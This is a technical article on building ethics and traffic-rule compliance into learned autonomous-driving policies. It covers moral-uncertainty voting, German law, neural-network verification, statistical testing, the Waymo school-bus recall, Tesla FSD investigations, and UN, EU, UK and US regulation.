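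Across 683 simulated scenes of junctions, merging and highway driving, the collective planner reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic planner. The risk to its own car rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the highest overall risk because it put its own car at so much risk. In one junction scene, the egoistic car turned left ahead of approaching traffic, while the collective and altruistic cars waited.

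A cost that counts risk to others should shift some of that risk to the car. The useful finding is that a fairly small increase in the car's risk brought a larger reduction in risk to others. Whether passengers should accept even an 8% increase is a moral question outside the scope of the simulation. The trade-off might also differ on a real road, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car and the researchers set by hand how well those road users could predict it.

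The collective planner also became more assertive when others could predict it well. In a merging scene, it took a narrow gap when its plan was easy to predict but waited for a larger one when its plan was harder to predict. A policy that only kept its distance from everyone wouldn't make this distinction.

### Two raters and 200 crashes

Developers can ask people which outcome is better instead of writing an ethical cost function. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues tried this in August 2026 in *The Ethical Decision Head*, using 200 written scenarios in which a collision is unavoidable. A network receives 40 numbers describing the scene, including how many pedestrians are in each possible path, and chooses once whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

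Two students with no training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes. A reward model trained on their preferences supplied 70% of the reward for training the policy. The policy chose the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties in 42.5% of the test scenarios. A version trained without the human feedback peaked at 90.3%.

Mbrice and colleagues attribute the difference to the raters' preferences. They report that in about half the scenarios the policy chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had rewarded, over the lowest casualty count. They conclude that such training teaches the ethics people practise rather than philosophers' definitions of ethics.

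The evidence for this is thin. Swerving left was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, and the policy trained on human feedback never chose it. A failure in training would explain why a car would swerve right but never left, while a preference for self-sacrifice or inaction would not. The paper describes the reward model as overfitting to noise in the preferences. The two accuracy figures also may not be comparable. The first is 17 out of 40 test scenarios, but the second, 90.3%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of scenarios out of either 40 or the full 200.

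Even if the explanation is right, it describes only two people, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. The study does illustrate the risk that a policy trained on preferences may learn something other than the principle its designers intended. It provides little evidence about which of the two versions is better. The version without feedback only had to find the smallest of three casualty counts in its input, so its score isn't evidence of moral reasoning. The researchers also tested a "Kantian" rule, which they defined as always staying on course, and they point out that a network could follow it without using any information about the scene.

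### Ethics from everyday behaviour

Human drivers have ethical habits, such as slowing near children, that nobody needs to write down or rate. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to achieve. If so, engineers could write a reward for the task alone and use recordings of human behaviour unrelated to that task to teach the policy ethical behaviour.

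Their method adjusts the reward only where people clearly agree. The policy receives a penalty if it tends to choose an action that people almost never take in that situation, and a bonus for taking an action that people nearly always take but it rarely chooses. The size of both depends on the KL divergence between the human policy and the learned one. The reward is otherwise unchanged, so the policy can still learn to drive better than the people in the recordings.

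In a test on a small grid, a robot had to fetch milk across a room with 16 babies, five of them crying. The reward covered only the milk. With the adjustment, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comforted more of the crying ones than the recorded "humans" had. In a driving version of the test, injured cats lie in the road, and the task reward doesn't account for them.

But the researchers generated the human behaviour themselves, using random movement that followed their own ethical rules 95% of the time in the milk task. The grid test shows that a policy can learn a rule that nearly everyone follows, but real drivers are less uniform. At the stop sign where 70% of drivers roll through, a 60% agreement threshold would give the policy a bonus for breaking the law. Ordinary recordings contain almost no unavoidable collisions, and a driver's swerve in the last half-second may be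 a reflex.

### Several moral theories at once

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, respond differently to the lack of an agreed answer. Each moral theory gets a *credence* $C_i$, the probability that the designer gives to its being right, and its own reward function $W_i$. The obvious way to combine them is a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_i C_i W_i.$$

In the classic trolley case, $X$ people are on the main track and one is on the side track. A utilitarian theory assigns −1 to diverting the trolley and $-X$ to doing nothing. A theory that counts only harm the agent actively causes assigns −1 and 0. With 50% credence in each theory, diverting has the higher weighted sum if $X$ is above 2. If the utilitarian theory measured the same harms in units a thousand times larger, its values would shrink to −0.001 and $-0.001X$, and diverting would have the higher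 sum only if $X$ exceeded 1,001. Only the theory's units have changed, and no common unit exists for comparing the two theories.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore use *Nash voting*, in which each ethical theory has the same budget for votes for or against actions, and its votes are weighted by its credence. In a single trolley case with two theories, each puts its whole budget on the action it ranks highest. The theory with the higher credence then always wins, even if it rates the actions almost equally and the other rates the chosen action as catastrophic. Nash voting also rarely selects a compromise, since an action that every theory ranks second gets no votes.

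*Variance voting* fixes the votes by formula. It divides each theory's preferences by how much they typically vary, $\sigma_i$, and chooses

$$\arg\max_a \sum_i C_i\, \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i},$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the return that theory $i$ expects from action $a$ and $\mu_i(s)$ is its average over the available actions. Suppose half the cases have two people on the main track and half have ten. The utilitarian preference for diverting is then 0.31 with two people and 2.8 with ten. The other theory's preference for doing nothing is 2 in both cases. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley to save ten people but not to save two.

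This sensible result can disappear when the agent gains an option that both theories reject. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" action, which scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the other. The new action greatly increases the variation in the utilitarian scores. With ten people on the track, the utilitarian preference shrinks to 0.06 and the other theory's to 0.22, so the agent does nothing.

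A car always has such options, because it can steer into a crowd. How much each theory influences ordinary driving would then depend on which terrible actions the designer lists. Ecoffet and Lehman tested their agents only in small grid worlds, and they don't claim that either voting method is best. They cite a proof that no deterministic voting system can meet all the basic requirements for a fair vote. The credences are inputs to the agents, like GIGAFLOW's reward coefficients, so a designer could change them later, which would be useful in a car.

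### Germany's rule on unavoidable harm

German law already sets some ethical rules for driverless vehicles. In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to let these vehicles move from trials to regular operation, at first in defined areas (the Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*). Section 1e of the Act requires them to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must take their importance into account, with human life as the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system must not weigh those lives further based on personal characteristics.

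A collision penalty helps the car avoid and reduce harm. Giving human life the highest priority is harder, because an ordinary reward allows any outcome to be traded off against others. Li and Okhrin's baseline reward, for example, penalises leaving the road as much as hitting a pedestrian, even if the only thing beside the road is a hedge. A higher penalty for hitting people would help, as would ranking danger to life above damage to property, as a rulebook does. But if even the smallest risk to life outranked everything else, the car would never drive. The designer still has to decide how small a risk the car may ignore, and section 1e gives no figure.

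A policy can also weigh people by personal characteristics without anyone intending it. If the recorded drivers gave children more room than adults, a clone that receives camera images may have learned to tell them apart. A policy that receives only each person's position and speed can't do this directly. To test a camera-based policy, engineers could change only a pedestrian's apparent age in an image and see whether the planned path changes. The law's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers such a difference, since it refers to a weighting the system provides for, and nobody designed this one.

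An older person is likely to suffer worse injuries than a younger one at the same impact speed, so a harm model that included age would predict injuries better. But using that model to choose whom to endanger looks like the weighting that section 1e prohibits. Leaving age out complies more clearly with that section, though the car may then do more harm.

The pedestrian, the cyclist and the occupant in the earlier example all face danger to life or health, so ranking people above property doesn't decide between them. The ban on using personal characteristics doesn't either, because neither staying nor swerving depends on who they are. Section 1e doesn't state whether the car should minimise the total risk or the largest individual risk. A manufacturer could probably defend either choice, but it has to train the policy to favour one.

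## Checking that a learned policy keeps the rules

A manufacturer that has trained a policy to follow a rule still has to check whether it does. Engineers can try to prove that the policy follows the rule across a whole range of situations, or they can run it many times and count the violations. A proof covers every case within its assumptions but is very hard to compute for large networks. Counting works for a network of any size, but ruling out rare violations takes an enormous number of trials.

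### Two neurons and a stop line

*Neural-network verification* computes limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a given set. The simplest method, *interval propagation*, replaces each input value with a range and passes the ranges through the network layer by layer.

Take an invented braking controller with two hidden neurons. Its inputs are the distance $d$ to the stop line at a red light, in metres, and the car's speed $v$, in metres per second. Its output $b$ is the braking in m/s²:

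$$h_1 = \max(0,\ v - 0.5d), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ v - 8), \qquad b = 2 + h_1 - 0.5h_2.$$

An engineer wants to prove that the car brakes at 4 m/s² or more whenever it is 8 to 12 m from the line and travelling at 9 to 11 m/s. Over this range, the first neuron's output $h_1$ runs from 3 (at 9 m/s and 12 m) to 7 (at 11 m/s and 8 m), and the second neuron's output $h_2$ lies between 1 and 3. Combining the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$ gives a lower limit on braking of $2 + 3 - 1.5 = 3.5$ m/s², and the opposite combination gives an upper limit of 8.5 m/s². The proof fails because the lower limit is below 4 m/s².

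The property still holds. The lower limit is too loose because it combines the smallest $h_1$, at 9 m/s, with the largest $h_2$, at 11 m/s, and the car can't travel at both speeds at once. Splitting the speeds into two ranges tightens it enough. The lower limit is $2 + 3 - 1 = 4$ from 9 to 10 m/s and $2 + 4 - 1.5 = 4.5$ from 10 to 11 m/s, so the car always brakes at 4 m/s² or more.

Better tools track formulas as well as ranges. Both neurons stay above zero on this set of inputs, so the output is exactly $6 + 0.5v - 0.5d$, which ranges from 4.5 to 7.5.

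Neurons whose range includes zero are the hard cases because each may be on or off. An exact answer may require checking every combination of these states, and 30 such neurons have more than a billion combinations. Exact verification is NP-hard, as Manas and colleagues note, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Interval propagation is much faster, but its limits may be too loose to prove anything.

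Driving networks are also large. ACAS Xu, a long-standing test case for verification tools, is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights each. The py123d_garage camera policy has 68 million weights.

### From one command to a whole stop

The proof above covers only a single braking command, so the car can still run the light. A car travelling at 11 m/s, 8 m from the line, needs to brake at a constant 7.6 m/s² to stop at the line. If the example controller acts ten times a second, it starts braking at 7.5 m/s², brakes slightly harder for a moment, and then eases off as the car slows, so the car crosses the line at about 2.6 m/s.

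*Closed-loop reachability* deals with this by following the car and the controller together. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for a widely used verification tool, writes the combined system as $g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$. Here $x$ is the state, $\pi$ the controller and $f$ the physics that turns a state and a command into the next state. Given a set of starting states $X_0$, the aim is to find every state the system can reach. Computing this exactly is generally intractable, so the tool computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the true one:

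$$\widehat{X}_{t+1} \supseteq g(\widehat{X}_t).$$

It then repeats the step from the new set. If no set contains a state where the car is moving past the line, the controller stops in time from every starting state, at least over the period checked.

Interval propagation overestimates the set of reachable states, and the surplus grows over successive steps. In the example, the possible speeds after a tenth of a second run from 8.35 to 10.45 m/s. Interval propagation gives 8.15 to 10.65 m/s because it combines the highest speed with the gentlest braking, and the next step starts from this wider range. After many steps, the computed set may include positions past the line that no car could reach. An overlap with the forbidden region is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the controller fails. Here the failure is real, so the engineer would have to retrain the controller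 or prove the property for a smaller set of starting states.

*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) replaces the computationally intensive part of the calculation with a second network that predicts the reachable set directly. This is much faster, but the prediction has errors. If it leaves out 20 cm that the car can reach, a manoeuvre that leads to a collision may pass the check. The result therefore counts as a proof only if the second network's error is also bounded.

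A safety filter removes the need to verify the policy itself, but Lin and colleagues stress that the filter's guarantee is only as reliable as its predictions of what other road users will do.

### Why pixels are a problem

The stop-line property is easy to write down in terms of distance and speed. A camera policy receives an image instead, and a one-megapixel colour image consists of 3 million numbers. To verify that such a policy never hits a pedestrian, engineers would first have to define the set of all images that show a pedestrian in the car's path, and nobody has a formula for that set.

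They can define a much smaller set of images, such as every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most 1% in each pixel. A proof over this set shows that slight noise won't change the braking in that scene. This matters because, as Manas and colleagues warn, subtle changes to an image can make a network mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. But if the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than 1%, and the proof no longer applies.

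Verification is harder when a parked van may hide a pedestrian, because the image alone does not determine whether it is safe to drive past. The rule "never hit a pedestrian" is about the street, so proving that a policy keeps it requires a model of how the street produces the network's input.

Engineers can start with an assumption about perception, for example that every unobstructed pedestrian within 40 m appears in the car's object list, no more than half a metre from their true position. They can then verify the planner over positions and speeds. Alternatively, they can train a network to generate images from positions and verify it together with the policy, but the proof covers only images that this network can generate.

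Either way, someone has to test the assumption on real data, so even a proof about the planner depends on statistics. Manas and colleagues describe *conformal prediction*, which replaces a detector's single answer with a set of answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability. At 99%, the set still misses the right answer one time in a hundred, and that figure holds only for scenes like those used to calibrate the method.

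### Thirty thousand clean approaches

Suppose a policy runs a red light with probability $p$ each time it approaches one, independently of the other approaches. The chance of $n$ approaches without a violation is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ gives $p = 2.996/n$, or about $3/n$.

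Engineers need about 30,000 red-light approaches without a violation to rule out a rate of one violation in 10,000. At that rate, a fleet that meets a million red lights a day would run about 100 of them.

A policy has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One that runs a light once in 20,000 approaches, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without a violation. If engineers see one violation, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and they need about 47,000 approaches in total. They also can't start again after each failure, because a policy at the limit passes the original test 5% of the time and has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

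The weakest assumption is that the trials are independent. Suppose a policy always runs the light at one junction in 10,000 and nowhere else. Engineers who test 300 junctions 100 times each record 30,000 approaches but have a 97% chance of missing the faulty junction. The effective number of trials is closer to 300. Varying the junctions, weather and traffic is therefore more informative than repeating the same approach.

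### Searching for the worst case

Random testing mostly produces uneventful driving, so *adversarial scenario search* uses an algorithm to look for situations in which the policy fails. In a cut-in, for example, the algorithm can vary the other car's speed, the gap it leaves and when it brakes. It simulates one version, measures the margin by which the policy keeps a formal rule, then changes the scenario to lower that margin. With six quantities and 20 values for each, testing every combination would take 64 million simulations, while a search guided by the margin may find a violation in a few hundred.

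A violation found this way is a counterexample that engineers can replay and fix, provided the scenario is plausible. Without limits on how the other cars drive, the algorithm can always produce a crash by driving one of them into the policy's car at full speed.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the algorithm didn't choose its scenarios at random and so the $3/n$ bound doesn't apply. To estimate a failure rate, engineers have to correct for how much more often dangerous situations occur in the tests than on real roads. Suppose the policy fails in 20 of 500 simulated cut-ins, or 4%, and such a cut-in happens on one real drive in 10,000. Cut-ins then cause about four failures per million drives. If the one-in-10,000 figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate will be wrong by the same factor.

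Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI "critic" that searches road data and tens of billions of simulated miles for bad driving, including breaches of traffic law. The post also describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer is partly learned, so Waymo needs evidence about how often it wrongly approves a trajectory.

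### One release later

Retraining a policy changes its weights, so a proof about the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones, although engineers can run the verifier again. The 30,000 clean approaches also came from the old policy. They are evidence about the new policy only to the extent that it behaves the same way, which still has to be checked.

A fault in Waymo's robotaxis illustrates the problem. In many US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus but set off again too early. Waymo gave its explanation in a filing to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

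The software had a feature to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses, and for some time this feature did not cause the fault. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it on to clear the road.

Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July, according to NHTSA, but those miles provided no evidence about a fault that a later release introduced. Engineers usually rerun a library of old scenes on each new release. This catches known faults that return, but it would catch a new fault like this one only if the library included a long enough wait behind a school bus.

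A software release may be replaced before it has driven enough miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Its cars would have to drive about 14 million miles on one release without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that the release has a lower rate. They were then driving two million miles a week, so this would take about seven weeks. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about two months.

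### 271 million miles

Waymo's published figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
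| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, while human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. They were in 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less than people do on the streets where the cars operate. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the data. It adjusted the human crash rates for where its cars drive, and raised the human injury-crash rate because an estimated 32% of those crashes aren't reported to the police. It couldn't adjust for the time of day. Analysts have also raised the limit that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo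 has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta in 8.6 million miles, a 100% reduction compared with human drivers. But the $3/n$ upper bound on its crash rate there is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta figures alone don't show an improvement. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, over 67.1 million miles. That lowers the upper bound to 0.04 per million miles, which is far enough below the human rate of 0.15 to show a real difference.

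The human drivers in these comparisons include drunk and distracted ones, so Waymo also compares its cars with a model of a better driver. Waymo (2022) introduced this model, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). It estimates when such a driver would react to a danger and what they would do to avoid it.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A modelled driver who takes one second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² hits the pedestrian at 9.2 m/s. An automated car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes equally hard stops after 20.6 m. The automated car does better than the modelled driver, but the comparison assumes that both are travelling at 15 m/s, although a careful driver might already have slowed down. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which applies NIEON to reconstructed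 fatal crashes, also distinguishes avoiding a conflict from responding well once in one.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica at drop-off time. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, so a fast reaction may not be enough to show that the car drove carefully.

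ReD (Reference Driver), a newer model that Waymo (2026) developed with the Dutch university TU Delft, covers more of this. It simulates how a careful and competent driver updates their beliefs as a scene unfolds, deals with uncertainty about other people's intentions, and chooses between braking and swerving. It can also represent a driver who anticipates a danger and avoids the conflict. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test a benchmark that the company also uses to judge itself.

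The crash rates and the comparisons with reference drivers don't measure whether a car obeys the law. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't affect either one. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer also said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That can be true even if the cars passed school buses illegally.

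### School buses after the fix

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. With the new software, a car no longer prioritizes clearing the road over staying stopped for the bus. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

Education Week (2026) reports that by late January the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, some of them after the recall, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of Atlanta's nine happened before the August release, the fault described in the recall report can't have caused them.

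One later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's system then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account. Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop.

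In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents took place after Waymo had finished updating the cars (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but citations don't capture every incident, and the first known one, in September 2025, didn't lead to a citation.

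The public evidence makes it hard to blame a learned policy for these violations. The original fault came from a deliberately designed feature, new predictions and a wrong order of priority between two goals. The recall report doesn't state whether the predictor was a trained network. In the January case, the immediate cause was a person's wrong answer, although the car requested that answer only because its own software hadn't resolved the question. In both cases the car had already stopped as the law requires, so the violation didn't happen because the software lacked the rule.

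### Tesla and red lights

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so a person must supervise it and remains legally responsible. In October 2025 the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 2.9 million cars with the system. The agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

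Many of the reports concern red lights. Eighteen complaints and one media report allege that a car failed to stop, failed to stay stopped or misread the signal. In six other cases, a car entered a junction on red and was then in a crash, and four of those crashes caused injuries. In at least some of them, the car had come to a complete stop first. Other reports describe cars that entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road.

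Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. Such clustering makes repeated tests at a few hundred junctions misleading.

The incidents fit several explanations. A car that stops at a red light and then sets off may have detected a green signal meant for another lane, a perception fault. It may also have learned this from human drivers who start moving just before the light changes, or who lawfully turn right on red. The complaints about wrongly displayed signals suggest a perception fault in some cases, but NHTSA hasn't named a cause. Investigators would need a record of which colour the network detected to tell these explanations apart. If it detected red and the car still went, the fault was in the planning.

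The counts also can't be used to calculate a violation rate. Supervising drivers prevent many violations, few people report near misses, and the document gives no mileage to divide by. By December 2025, the regulator was citing 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to EVMagz. A rise like this may reflect publicity as well as how the cars drive.

Other investigations concern different parts of the system. One NHTSA investigation, which involves nine crashes, one of them fatal, examines how FSD performs in poor visibility, mainly a question of perception. CarPro's *Feds Upgrade Probe Of Tesla Self-Driving System* (2026) reports that the agency upgraded it in March 2026 to cover about 3.2 million vehicles. In October, NHTSA was examining whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed speed limits near schools, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim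 of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). If they do, the cars may have learned to speed from human drivers, or their software may fail to identify where and when the lower limits apply.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in which companies had reported that one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems was engaged. An engaged system didn't necessarily cause the crash, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for outsiders to find out whether it did.

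### What regulators ask for

Regulators can require a car to obey traffic rules, to drive at least as well as a competent person, or to have a *safety case*. Most current and upcoming regulations combine these requirements. Waymo describes its safety case as a formal explanation, with supporting evidence, of how it determines that a system is safe enough to drive without a human driver. That evidence can combine proofs, simulations and road data.

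United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, has been in force since January 2021. It applies to cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person remains available to take over. The system must comply with the traffic rules of the country it drives in and avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. One way to decide whether a collision is preventable is to model a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk from a car cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.

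In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft of a broader regulation that would cover automated driving systems in general, and it planned to send the draft to a vote in June. The regulation would require a safety case and an audited safety management system, and it also uses the competent and careful driver as a standard. UN vehicle regulations enter into force at least six months after adoption, so this one could not bind manufacturers before about the start of 2027.

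In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has governed the approval of fully automated vehicles since September 2022. It requires compliance with traffic rules, and the authorities assess the manufacturer's safety evidence. Manufacturers set their own targets for acceptable risk, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure. By the $3/n$ bound, demonstrating this rate on the road would take 30 million hours without a death. At an assumed average of 20 mph, Waymo's 271 million miles come to about 14 million hours, so a manufacturer can't show before launch that it meets such a target through road testing alone.

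Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but the government did not plan to have the full approval scheme running until the second half of 2027. The Act requires a self-driving car to travel "safely and legally". It defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, but sets no numerical limit. The government must also set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

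US federal regulators mostly act after a car is on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which largely concern equipment. For example, NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reports that in September 2026 regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, which lacks the steering wheel, mirrors and brake pedal that vehicles normally need. A standing order from 2021 requires operators to report crashes, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect.

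States set most traffic rules. Texas law requires every driver to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, so the Waymo car and the five human drivers in Austin all broke the law. The car's behaviour that morning would still have counted as normal in a comparison with typical drivers.
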